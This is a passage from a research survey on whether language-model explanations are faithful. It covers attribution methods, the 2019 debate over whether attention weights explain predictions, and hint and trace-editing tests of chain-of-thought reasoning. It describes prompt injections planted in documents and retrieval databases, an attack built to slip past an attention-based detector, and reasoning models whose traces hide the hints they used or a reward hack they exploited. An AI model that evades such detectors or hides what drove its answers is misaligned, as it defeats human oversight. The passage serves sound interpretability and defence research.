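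For a chat assistant, an equivalent test would take two prompts that lead to the same answer, remove the same passage from each, and compare how much the probability of the whole answer falls. If an attribution method's scores shift from one passage to another between the prompts and the measured effects shift in the same way, the model's dependence on the passages has changed. If the effects stay the same, the shift in scores more likely comes from the method. Comparing the probability of the whole answer is a stricter check than Sengupta and colleagues' requirement that the decoded answer or the top token stay the same. Repeated passages need to be removed both individually and together, or the test will miss their joint effect.

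Comparing several attribution methods is easier but less conclusive. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested three image networks on 2,430 chest X-rays that all three classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. They measured how much each network's highlighted regions overlapped between the two stages, using methods that included two relatives of GradCAM. InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). Fine-tuning had changed the networks, so some change in the highlighted regions was appropriate, but neither method alone could show how much.

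## Do attention weights show which words mattered?

Attribution methods often disagree, and attention weights look like a way out, because the model itself computes them on the way to its answer. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight αᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The layer multiplies the vector at each position, hᵢ, by its weight and passes on the sum:

h = Σ αᵢhᵢ

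A large weight seems to mark a word that mattered. In 2019, three papers disputed whether it does.

### Moving and removing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry information from each word to the next. These LSTMs read each text in both directions, and a single attention layer combined the results. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

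They compared attention with gradients and occlusion using Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

A τ of 0.4 therefore means that two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. On film reviews (IMDB), attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with occlusion. On forum posts about hockey or baseball, both figures were below 0.15. Unimportant words can lower τ, since their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and occlusion, which was generally much higher.

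They then changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original attention emphasized "waste". Other weights emphasized "was" and gave the same score, and randomly shuffling the weights moved the score by a median of only 0.006. A systematic search that let classifiers' predictions move by no more than 0.01 still found very different weights for many examples in every dataset. Shuffling changed predictions a lot mainly for hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few telling words decided those predictions.

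Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the classifier's score is θ·h, it equals Σ αᵢ(θ·hᵢ), a weighted average of one score per position. Suppose three positions score 0, 4 and 0. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 3.2, but swapping the first two weights gives 0.4. Now suppose the LSTM has already spread the evidence across positions, so they score 3.1, 3.3 and 3.2. Any weights then give a score between 3.1 and 3.3, and a large weight on one position doesn't reveal which word the evidence came from. Consistent with this, when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, τ between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the forum posts.

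Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's label changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Setting the largest weight to zero usually affected the output more than doing the same to a random weight, but often not by much. In recurrent models that put attention on whole sentences, the label stayed the same in both cases for 84% to 90% of documents.

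They also removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed. This took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients usually took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

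### Would a trained model produce such weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention agrees poorly with gradients and occlusion, but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using components that learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each example. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 numbers while keeping only one output unchanged. Finding alternative weights this way doesn't show that any trained model would produce them.

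Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They made all the weights equal and compared F1 scores, which combine a classifier's precision and recall. On one set of news articles, the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights on that task reveals little about whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes summaries, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

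They then trained a rival LSTM to copy the original's predictions while using different attention:

loss = TVD(ŷ_rival, ŷ_original) − λ · KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the attention weights, and λ sets how much KL counts. One such rival, trained on IMDB, had clearly different attention but was as accurate as the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. But because one set of learned parameters had to work for every review, the rivals' attention generally could not change as much as it had in Jain and Wallace's work for the same change in prediction. The exception was SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, where attention could change almost freely.

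Another test used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. The table gives that network's F1 scores with weights from different sources. The anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in hospital summaries.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
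| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were the best guide on three tasks and practically tied on anemia, while the rival's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Trained attention evidently captures some information about which words are useful for a task. This doesn't establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a word can be useful to a second network even if the LSTM didn't rely on it.

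The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer *an* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. But they also confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and they advise caution in using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Many layers and many heads

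*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this debate largely concerned classifiers. Attention weights are harder to interpret in a generative transformer. Every layer applies attention, so above the first layer each position already contains information from earlier positions. The spreading of information that made weights hard to interpret in a single LSTM can therefore happen in each layer. Each layer also has many heads with separate weights. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, so there are 672 weights between a token and any earlier one.

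A weight also doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. If two positions hold the same vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections for problems of this kind, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) that accounts for the vectors' lengths.

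The shuffling test doesn't apply directly to transformers either. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that Jain and Wallace shuffled a single list of weights, while a transformer has a matrix of them. In its experiments the values in these matrices were fairly uniform, and shuffling nearly equal values should have little effect whether or not they show which words mattered.

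### Learning which heads to trust

Raw attention weights gave mixed results on instruction-tuned models, both in Huang and Chan's soft-deletion comparison and in the tests of ContextCite. In the ContextCite tests, attention averaged over all heads did badly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, attribute such failures to differences between heads. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of a football player's field goals. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while two other heads favored seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head. If aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to passage s while the model writes the answer, the passage's score is

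score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

To learn the coefficients θ, AT2 blocks the model's attention to random sets of tokens, about half the text at a time, and records how probable the original answer still is. It then adjusts θ until the scores predict those effects. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 trials each takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer takes no further trials.

The researchers tested AT2 on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested how well it traces the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, back to the model's reasoning. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It roughly matched ContextCite's method of fitting a new linear model to each answer, even when that method used many trials. This was true even on Phi, where averaged attention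 did poorly.

Each explanation took less than half as long as one run of the model, while ContextCite's approach requires at least 32 runs. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the training time after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

Like ContextCite, AT2 is trained and evaluated on the effects of removing text, which may not show how the language model uses intact text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention weights miss effects that depend on several tokens together, and that they relate to all the likely next tokens, not just the one the model writes. For example, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 would probably attend to the evidence for both.

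### Finding planted passages

As with ContextCite, planted text provides a more independent check. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention to find passages that an attacker had added to make a model give a wrong answer. In some experiments, they inserted an instruction five times into documents averaging more than 10,000 words. In others, they added five passages of false information to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question.

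Researchers found two problems with averaging attention over a passage. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as periods, and the weights on the remaining tokens are noisy. Passages that serve the same purpose also split attention between them, because a head's weights add up to 1. If five tokens get equal weight, none can receive more than 0.2.

AttnTrace therefore averages only the five largest token weights in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. With five planted passages, a subset contains two of them on average, so attention is split among fewer planted passages.

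For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table shows the share of the five top-ranked passages that were planted and the average time per answer. MuSiQue and HotpotQA are sets of questions that each require several pieces of information. TracLLM searches a long text for influential passages by combining several tests that remove text.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False information (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
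|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Keep only one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method here and much faster than ContextCite or TracLLM. Removing one passage at a time failed because the other copies still produced the answer, as with the repeated instruction to answer in French. Giving the model a single passage and checking how probable the answer is was nearly as accurate as AttnTrace on planted instructions and took a fifth of the time. This test is less suitable when several passages produce an answer only in combination. With two such passages, AttnTrace found at least 98% of the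 planted text, about as much as TracLLM or more, in a small fraction of the time.

AT2 did worse than plain averaging on all three datasets with false information. Wang and colleagues suspect that the useful heads differ between tasks, although AT2's coefficients carried over well to new tasks in its original tests. Before using learned coefficients on a new kind of problem, a developer should probably check them against the effects of removing parts of the input.

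The attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5 are not public, so Wang and colleagues ran the text and the answer through Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention instead. Removing the passages it ranked highest cut the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This drop shows that the passages affected GPT-5's answers, although Llama's weights can't show how GPT-5 processed the text.

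### Usable evidence after calibration

These results don't overturn the 2019 finding. AT2 and AttnTrace both respond to the weakness of averaged attention, and their success shows that attention provides usable evidence once researchers calibrate it against interventions or known causes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need causal tests. In instruction-tuned models, averaged attention still agrees poorly with other measures of importance, but how poorly depends on the model, and a suitable weighting of the heads can correct much of the problem.

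The 2019 experiments also found that very different attention weights can leave the output the same. No published study seems to have rerun those experiments on an instruction-tuned model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* describes a related test that redistributes 16% to 24% of the attention and checks whether the model's behavior changes, but only on base models.

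An attack on AttnTrace provides more direct evidence about instruction-tuned models. Wang and colleagues optimized planted text to force a chosen answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while drawing as little attention as possible in one layer. The attack produced the chosen answer in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first every time the attack succeeded. It was apparently hard for text to strongly influence the answer while drawing little attention. However, unlike the 2019 experiments, which changed the attention weights for a fixed text, this one changed the text and left the model unchanged.

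Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival network would be the better design to repeat. An experimenter could fine-tune a copy of a chat assistant to keep the original's output probabilities while shifting its attention to other words. The comparison should use the probabilities of whole answers, because counting changed outputs, as Serrano and Smith did with labels, would be too crude. Serrano and Smith warn that with as many possible outputs as a language model has, almost any alteration might change the top choice.

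## Is a model's own account of its reasons faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that an explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful just because it comes from the model itself. That origin makes a chat assistant's written reasons look trustworthy, as it does attention weights. A developer's claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any other explanation. The warning predates chat assistants, which can explain themselves before or after answering. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, whereas a self-explanation that the user requests afterwards cannot. Researchers have tested both, mostly by making a known change and checking whether the written reasons reflect it.

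### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) looked for words that change a model's answer but don't appear in its explanation. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a small language model, each on a single task, to give a label and a reason. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and gave the reason that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which makes sense for a man in black. But the new explanation didn't mention the color and said instead that a man is not a tall person.

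The inserted words came from a second model trained to propose them and from a random choice of adjectives and adverbs. For 31% to 37% of examples on this task, at least one inserted word changed the model's answer but was not mentioned in its explanation. The same happened for 43% to 59% of examples on two tests of common sense. Trying more words would probably produce more failures, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

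A failure proves that the explanation left out something that affected the answer, but not that the stated reason is false, because the new word may have changed how the model used the other words. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the test but points out that it reveals nothing about faithfulness when the answer stays the same.

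### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to reasoning traces. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), Turpin's team added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right choice was always (A). An explanation failed the test if the bias changed the answer and the trace didn't mention it. In a simplified illustration, a model correctly works out that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but when the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3.

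Such a failure proves that the trace omits a cause of the answer, but it doesn't prove concealment. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize the bias, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. The objection is fair, but the reader still gets an argument about factorials when the decisive factor was the user's suggestion.

### Editing the reasoning trace

A hint test checks what the trace leaves out. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether the model uses the trace at all. They worked mainly with a chat assistant of 175 billion parameters at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and changed its traces in four ways:

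- They cut the trace short and asked for the answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the trace.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplies the two and gets 7.2%, one of the choices. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, so its answer depended on the trace.

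For the cutting test, let s(t) be the share of answers that match the final one when the model sees only a fraction t of its trace. The area over that curve,

∫₀¹ (1 − s(t)) dt,

is zero if the model would have given the same answer from the start, and grows as the answer depends more on later steps. The table shows it for five of the eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
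|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the trace hardly ever changed the answer. This shows that the model didn't need the trace, but the trace could still be right. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct calculation. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful, though there is less reason to expect it.

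A changed answer also shows only that the text had an effect, and the model might be using the text in a way that readers can't see. The other two changes test for this. Replacing the text with dots gave the model the same amount of room to compute but didn't improve its accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of a trace. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

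Lanham and colleagues also compared assistants of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, the trace changed the answer more often for the model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance on the trace decreased with model size and increased with the difficulty of the sum. Models probably rely less on the trace when they can find the answer without it.

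Those models had no special training in reasoning, and size now seems to matter less. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes newer experiments in which models relied more on their traces when the problem required more computation or when developers had trained them for reasoning. Larger models without that training tended to bypass their traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which traces tended to be faithful when the model could not do well without them. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" traces, which continue long after the model has settled on an answer.

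### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a test that changes neither the meaning of the prompt nor the trace. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to find which input tokens contributed to the answer and which contributed to the explanation. If φⱼᵗ is the contribution of input token j to output token t, its average share over an output of T tokens is

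cⱼ = (1/T) · Σₜ [φⱼᵗ/Σᵢ|φᵢᵗ|]

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the lists of shares for the answer and the explanation. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that the input contributed to both in more similar ways. On the sentence-comparison task, with explanations requested after the answer, the score was −0.11 for the base version of Llama-2-7b and 0.13 for its chat version. The corresponding scores for Mistral-7B were −0.08 and 0.18. The Falcon models showed no clear pattern.

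A low score means that, according to Shapley values, different parts of the input drove the answer and the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider agreement necessary for faithfulness. That seems too strict, because writing a full sentence requires information that choosing a label doesn't. A high score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful either. If a professor's suggested answer drove both the model's choice and a made-up argument for it, the two lists of shares would agree closely, even if the argument never mentioned the professor.

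The earlier tests were also run on 11 open models, with 100 examples per task. The next table gives the share of sentence-comparison examples that passed. GPT-2 is a much weaker base model.

| Test | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | 52% | 60% | 58% |
| Plant a hint | 38% | 47% | 100% |
| Cut the trace short | 27% | 32% | 0% |
| Replace the trace with dots | 27% | 38% | 0% |
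| Add a mistake to the trace | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| Reword the trace | 71% | 59% | 100% |

GPT-2 was an accidental null model for these tests because its answers hardly changed when a hint was planted or the trace was altered. It therefore always passed the hint and rewording tests and always failed the three tests that reward a changed answer, but these results are not evidence about its reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

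The chat models' failures on the word-insertion test repeat the result from the fine-tuned T5 models, so the warning that plausible reasons may not be the real ones also applies to instruction-tuned models. The base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon did badly too, passing the hint test in only 1% to 6% of cases on this task. But with a trace, none of these base models got more than 42% of the answers right, where guessing would give 33%, so their explanations are poor evidence about those of models that can do the task.

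### Hints in reasoning models

Reasoning models are instruction-tuned models that developers have trained further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long traces before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they leveled off. When reinforcement learning instead taught a model to exploit flaws in the scoring, the traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

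Even so, reasoning models mentioned the cue more often overall than ordinary chat models did, although the rate varied a great deal between cues. This result comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which compared reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families with the best of seven other models for each cue.

Young extended the hint test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions, including some graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint might attribute that answer to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier response, or to unauthorized access to the answer key. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. A separate keyword search looked for references to the hint in the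 trace and in the final answer.

| Model | Trace acknowledges hint (judge) | Keywords in trace | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

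Across all 12 models, the judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases. A second procedure, which searched for phrases and then asked three other models about unclear cases, found one in 82.6%. The two differed most on hints that cited a professor's opinion, where the second procedure found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and the judge in 53.9%, probably because a trace can include the opinion without identifying it as the reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

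Acknowledgment was least common, at 35.5%, for hints about the model's own earlier answer. Part of this may be an artifact, because models sometimes switch answers for no clear reason. These hints seemed to change only 650 of 5,976 answers, compared with 3,232 for hints about unauthorized access. If 3% of runs had moved to the hinted answer by chance, those runs would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases but only about a twentieth of the 3,232. The test would count all of them as unfaithful, although the hint had not influenced the answer.

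GPT-OSS-120B often referred to the hint in its trace but never in its final answer, so anyone who read only the answer would miss the hint's influence. The gap between trace and answer is large enough to hold despite the crude keyword search used to measure it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found a similar gap by inserting text into the trace itself. Adding a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln" sharply changed DeepSeek-R1's answers. With extreme versions of such thoughts, the share of answers containing the item to avoid fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. The model's explanations disclosed the inserted reasoning in only 5.1% of those cases, and in 35.3% when the inserted reasoning was more plausible. For Qwen3-8B, the disclosure rates were 1.0% and 14.2%. In this experiment, the trace did shape the answer, but the later explanation was unfaithful. Although the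 models had not written the inserted thoughts themselves, the researchers knew exactly what had changed the answer, which is rare in this field. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier cases in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that they were using.

The length of a trace doesn't reliably indicate whether it is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the unfaithful response was usually the shorter of a pair, and Young found no consistent relationship across models. Developers also can't assume that traces will remain as informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the newest models.

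### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any short explanation must leave something out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, where at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer.

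Many of the traces that failed because they left out the hint were still connected to the answer by other tests. In many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and the rate reached 60%. Another test, FUR, trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes when the model responds without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

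They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses, kept the n that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the c that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k such responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint from a professor, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a label in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many traces are merely incomplete.

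But the measure almost automatically rises with k, the number of responses sampled. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor's hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A high score does show that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally reads only one response, which would leave the hint out 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's last argument, which uses causal mediation analysis, is stronger. This method separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning trace from the part that bypasses it. To measure the first part, an experimenter can remove the hint from the question but keep the trace that the model wrote with the hint present. If the model still tends towards the hinted answer, the trace carries the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found this influence even in traces that never mention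 the hint.

Suppose a professor's opinion leads the model to write a bad argument for (A), and the argument then leads it to answer (A). The trace is faithful about the last step but omits the opinion that started it. That may be enough for a reader who wants to find the flaw in the argument. It isn't enough for one who wants to know why the model chose (A) when it would otherwise have chosen (B), because the omitted opinion was the only difference. Whether the trace would help a reader predict the model's next answer is a separate question.

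### Training a model to describe itself

Developers can try to train models to report such influences if they don't do so on their own. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens inside a model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to describe the results. In one experiment, they ran Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". The copy had to say whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and to what.

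The trained copy got everything right in 83% of cases, compared with 9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The untrained model answered that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint had changed the answer in about half of them. A Llama model with the same training reached 58%, so the trained Qwen explained Qwen's behavior better than Llama did. Results were similar when the task was to predict the effect of replacing some of the model's internal activations with those from another text. The trained copy was right in 64% of cases, the Llama model in 54% and the untrained model in 5%.

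In a third task, the explainer had to describe what activates a sparse autoencoder feature from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions. Reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored 59, and the untrained model's best attempt out of five scored 40. But Llama-3-8B, a different version, scored 77. Li and colleagues suggest that explanation quality depends on how similar the two models' activations are, which would mean that a similar model can explain a model as well as the model itself can.

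These results show that models can learn to report some of the causes of their own behavior. The training covered fixed questions about known interventions, so it's unclear whether a model would then mention a hint in an ordinary conversation. The fine-tuned copy also describes the original model, not its own altered weights. Li and colleagues recommend checking such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

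### When the yardstick is itself in doubt

The measurements used for training are more reliable for some of the three tasks than for others. Removing a hint and rerunning the model shows directly whether the answer changes. But a description of a feature is an interpretation, and Heap and colleagues found that such descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights. A model that learns to reproduce them may be learning labeling conventions as well as facts about itself.

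The problem is more serious when the training target comes from an attribution method. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used two instruction-tuned Llama models and sampled five explanations for each answer. Much like CC-SHAP, it scored each explanation by how closely the ranking of input words for the explanation matched the ranking for the answer. It then trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest-scoring one. The training improved the scores without making the answers less accurate, and the improvement carried over to other sets of questions.

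Models trained to agree with one attribution method, LIME, did not improve when measured with another, integrated gradients, or vice versa. The two methods already disagreed before this training. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. With cosine similarity, the order reversed, to 0.08 for LIME and 0.02 for integrated gradients. The same explanations can therefore look more or less faithful depending on the attribution method and the similarity measure.

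Attribution methods measure different things, so a gain under one of them may still be real. But it counts as a gain in faithfulness only if that method is faithful. On instruction-tuned models, both LIME and integrated gradients have the problems with altered text, baselines and approximation that earlier tests exposed. Using such a method to certify written explanations passes its errors on to them. Training a model to match the method makes this worse, because the model is also rewarded for matching the errors.

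*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a better check must be independent of the explanation and able to refute it. A planted hint would provide such a check for models trained on attributions. If the training had made their explanations more faithful, the explanations should mention the hint more often when it changed the answer.

Some self-explanations can be checked without any attribution method. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models to classify food recalls and film reviews, then quote the most important phrase. The quoted phrases often matched those that people had marked, but they didn't fully match the models' processing. The comparison with the models' processing relied partly on gradients and attention, so it shares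 the weakness of attribution methods.

Randl and colleagues also asked the model to reverse its decision by changing the text as little as possible. One negative review said that a film contained hints of being a blast, and continued, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama-3-8B changed this to "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Anyone can test this explanation by giving the new review to the model in a fresh conversation. If the answer doesn't become "positive", the explanation was wrong. If it does, the changed words were enough to reverse the decision, though not necessarily for the reason a reader would assume. The researchers found that many of the rewritten texts did reverse the decision, but that each one needs to be checked.

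## Do explanations help predict what the model will do next?

An explanation that leaves out some causes of an answer can still be useful if it helps someone predict how the model will respond to the next input. Simulatability tests measure this benefit by comparing an observer's predictions with what the model does, so nobody needs to know the model's real reasoning. Researchers have also proved that the scores from two popular attribution methods cannot always help with these predictions.

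### What a score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied questions about how a model's output would change if one part of its input changed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a better credit score would raise the chance of approval, or a doctor might ask whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Its baseline for completeness can be a set of inputs, in which case the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over that set.

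Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each input, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … It requires each input to get the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

With a single input and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes the score at f(x) − f(0). Suppose three models all output 0 at x = 0. Model A's output rises steadily to 2 at x = 1 and keeps rising. Model B's output rises to 3 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing 2 at x = 1. At x = 1 the input's score is 2 for both models, but a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C's output rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing 0 at x = 1. Its score there is 0, although its output is changing quickly.

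The theorem extends this to any rule for reading the scores. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near x, and sees only the scores. Specificity is the chance of recognizing a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing a falling one, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Then, whatever the rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

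Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, as does always answering "rises".

The theorem applies when the input can vary around x, the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about, and the possible models include functions that behave in either way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units easily meet the last condition.

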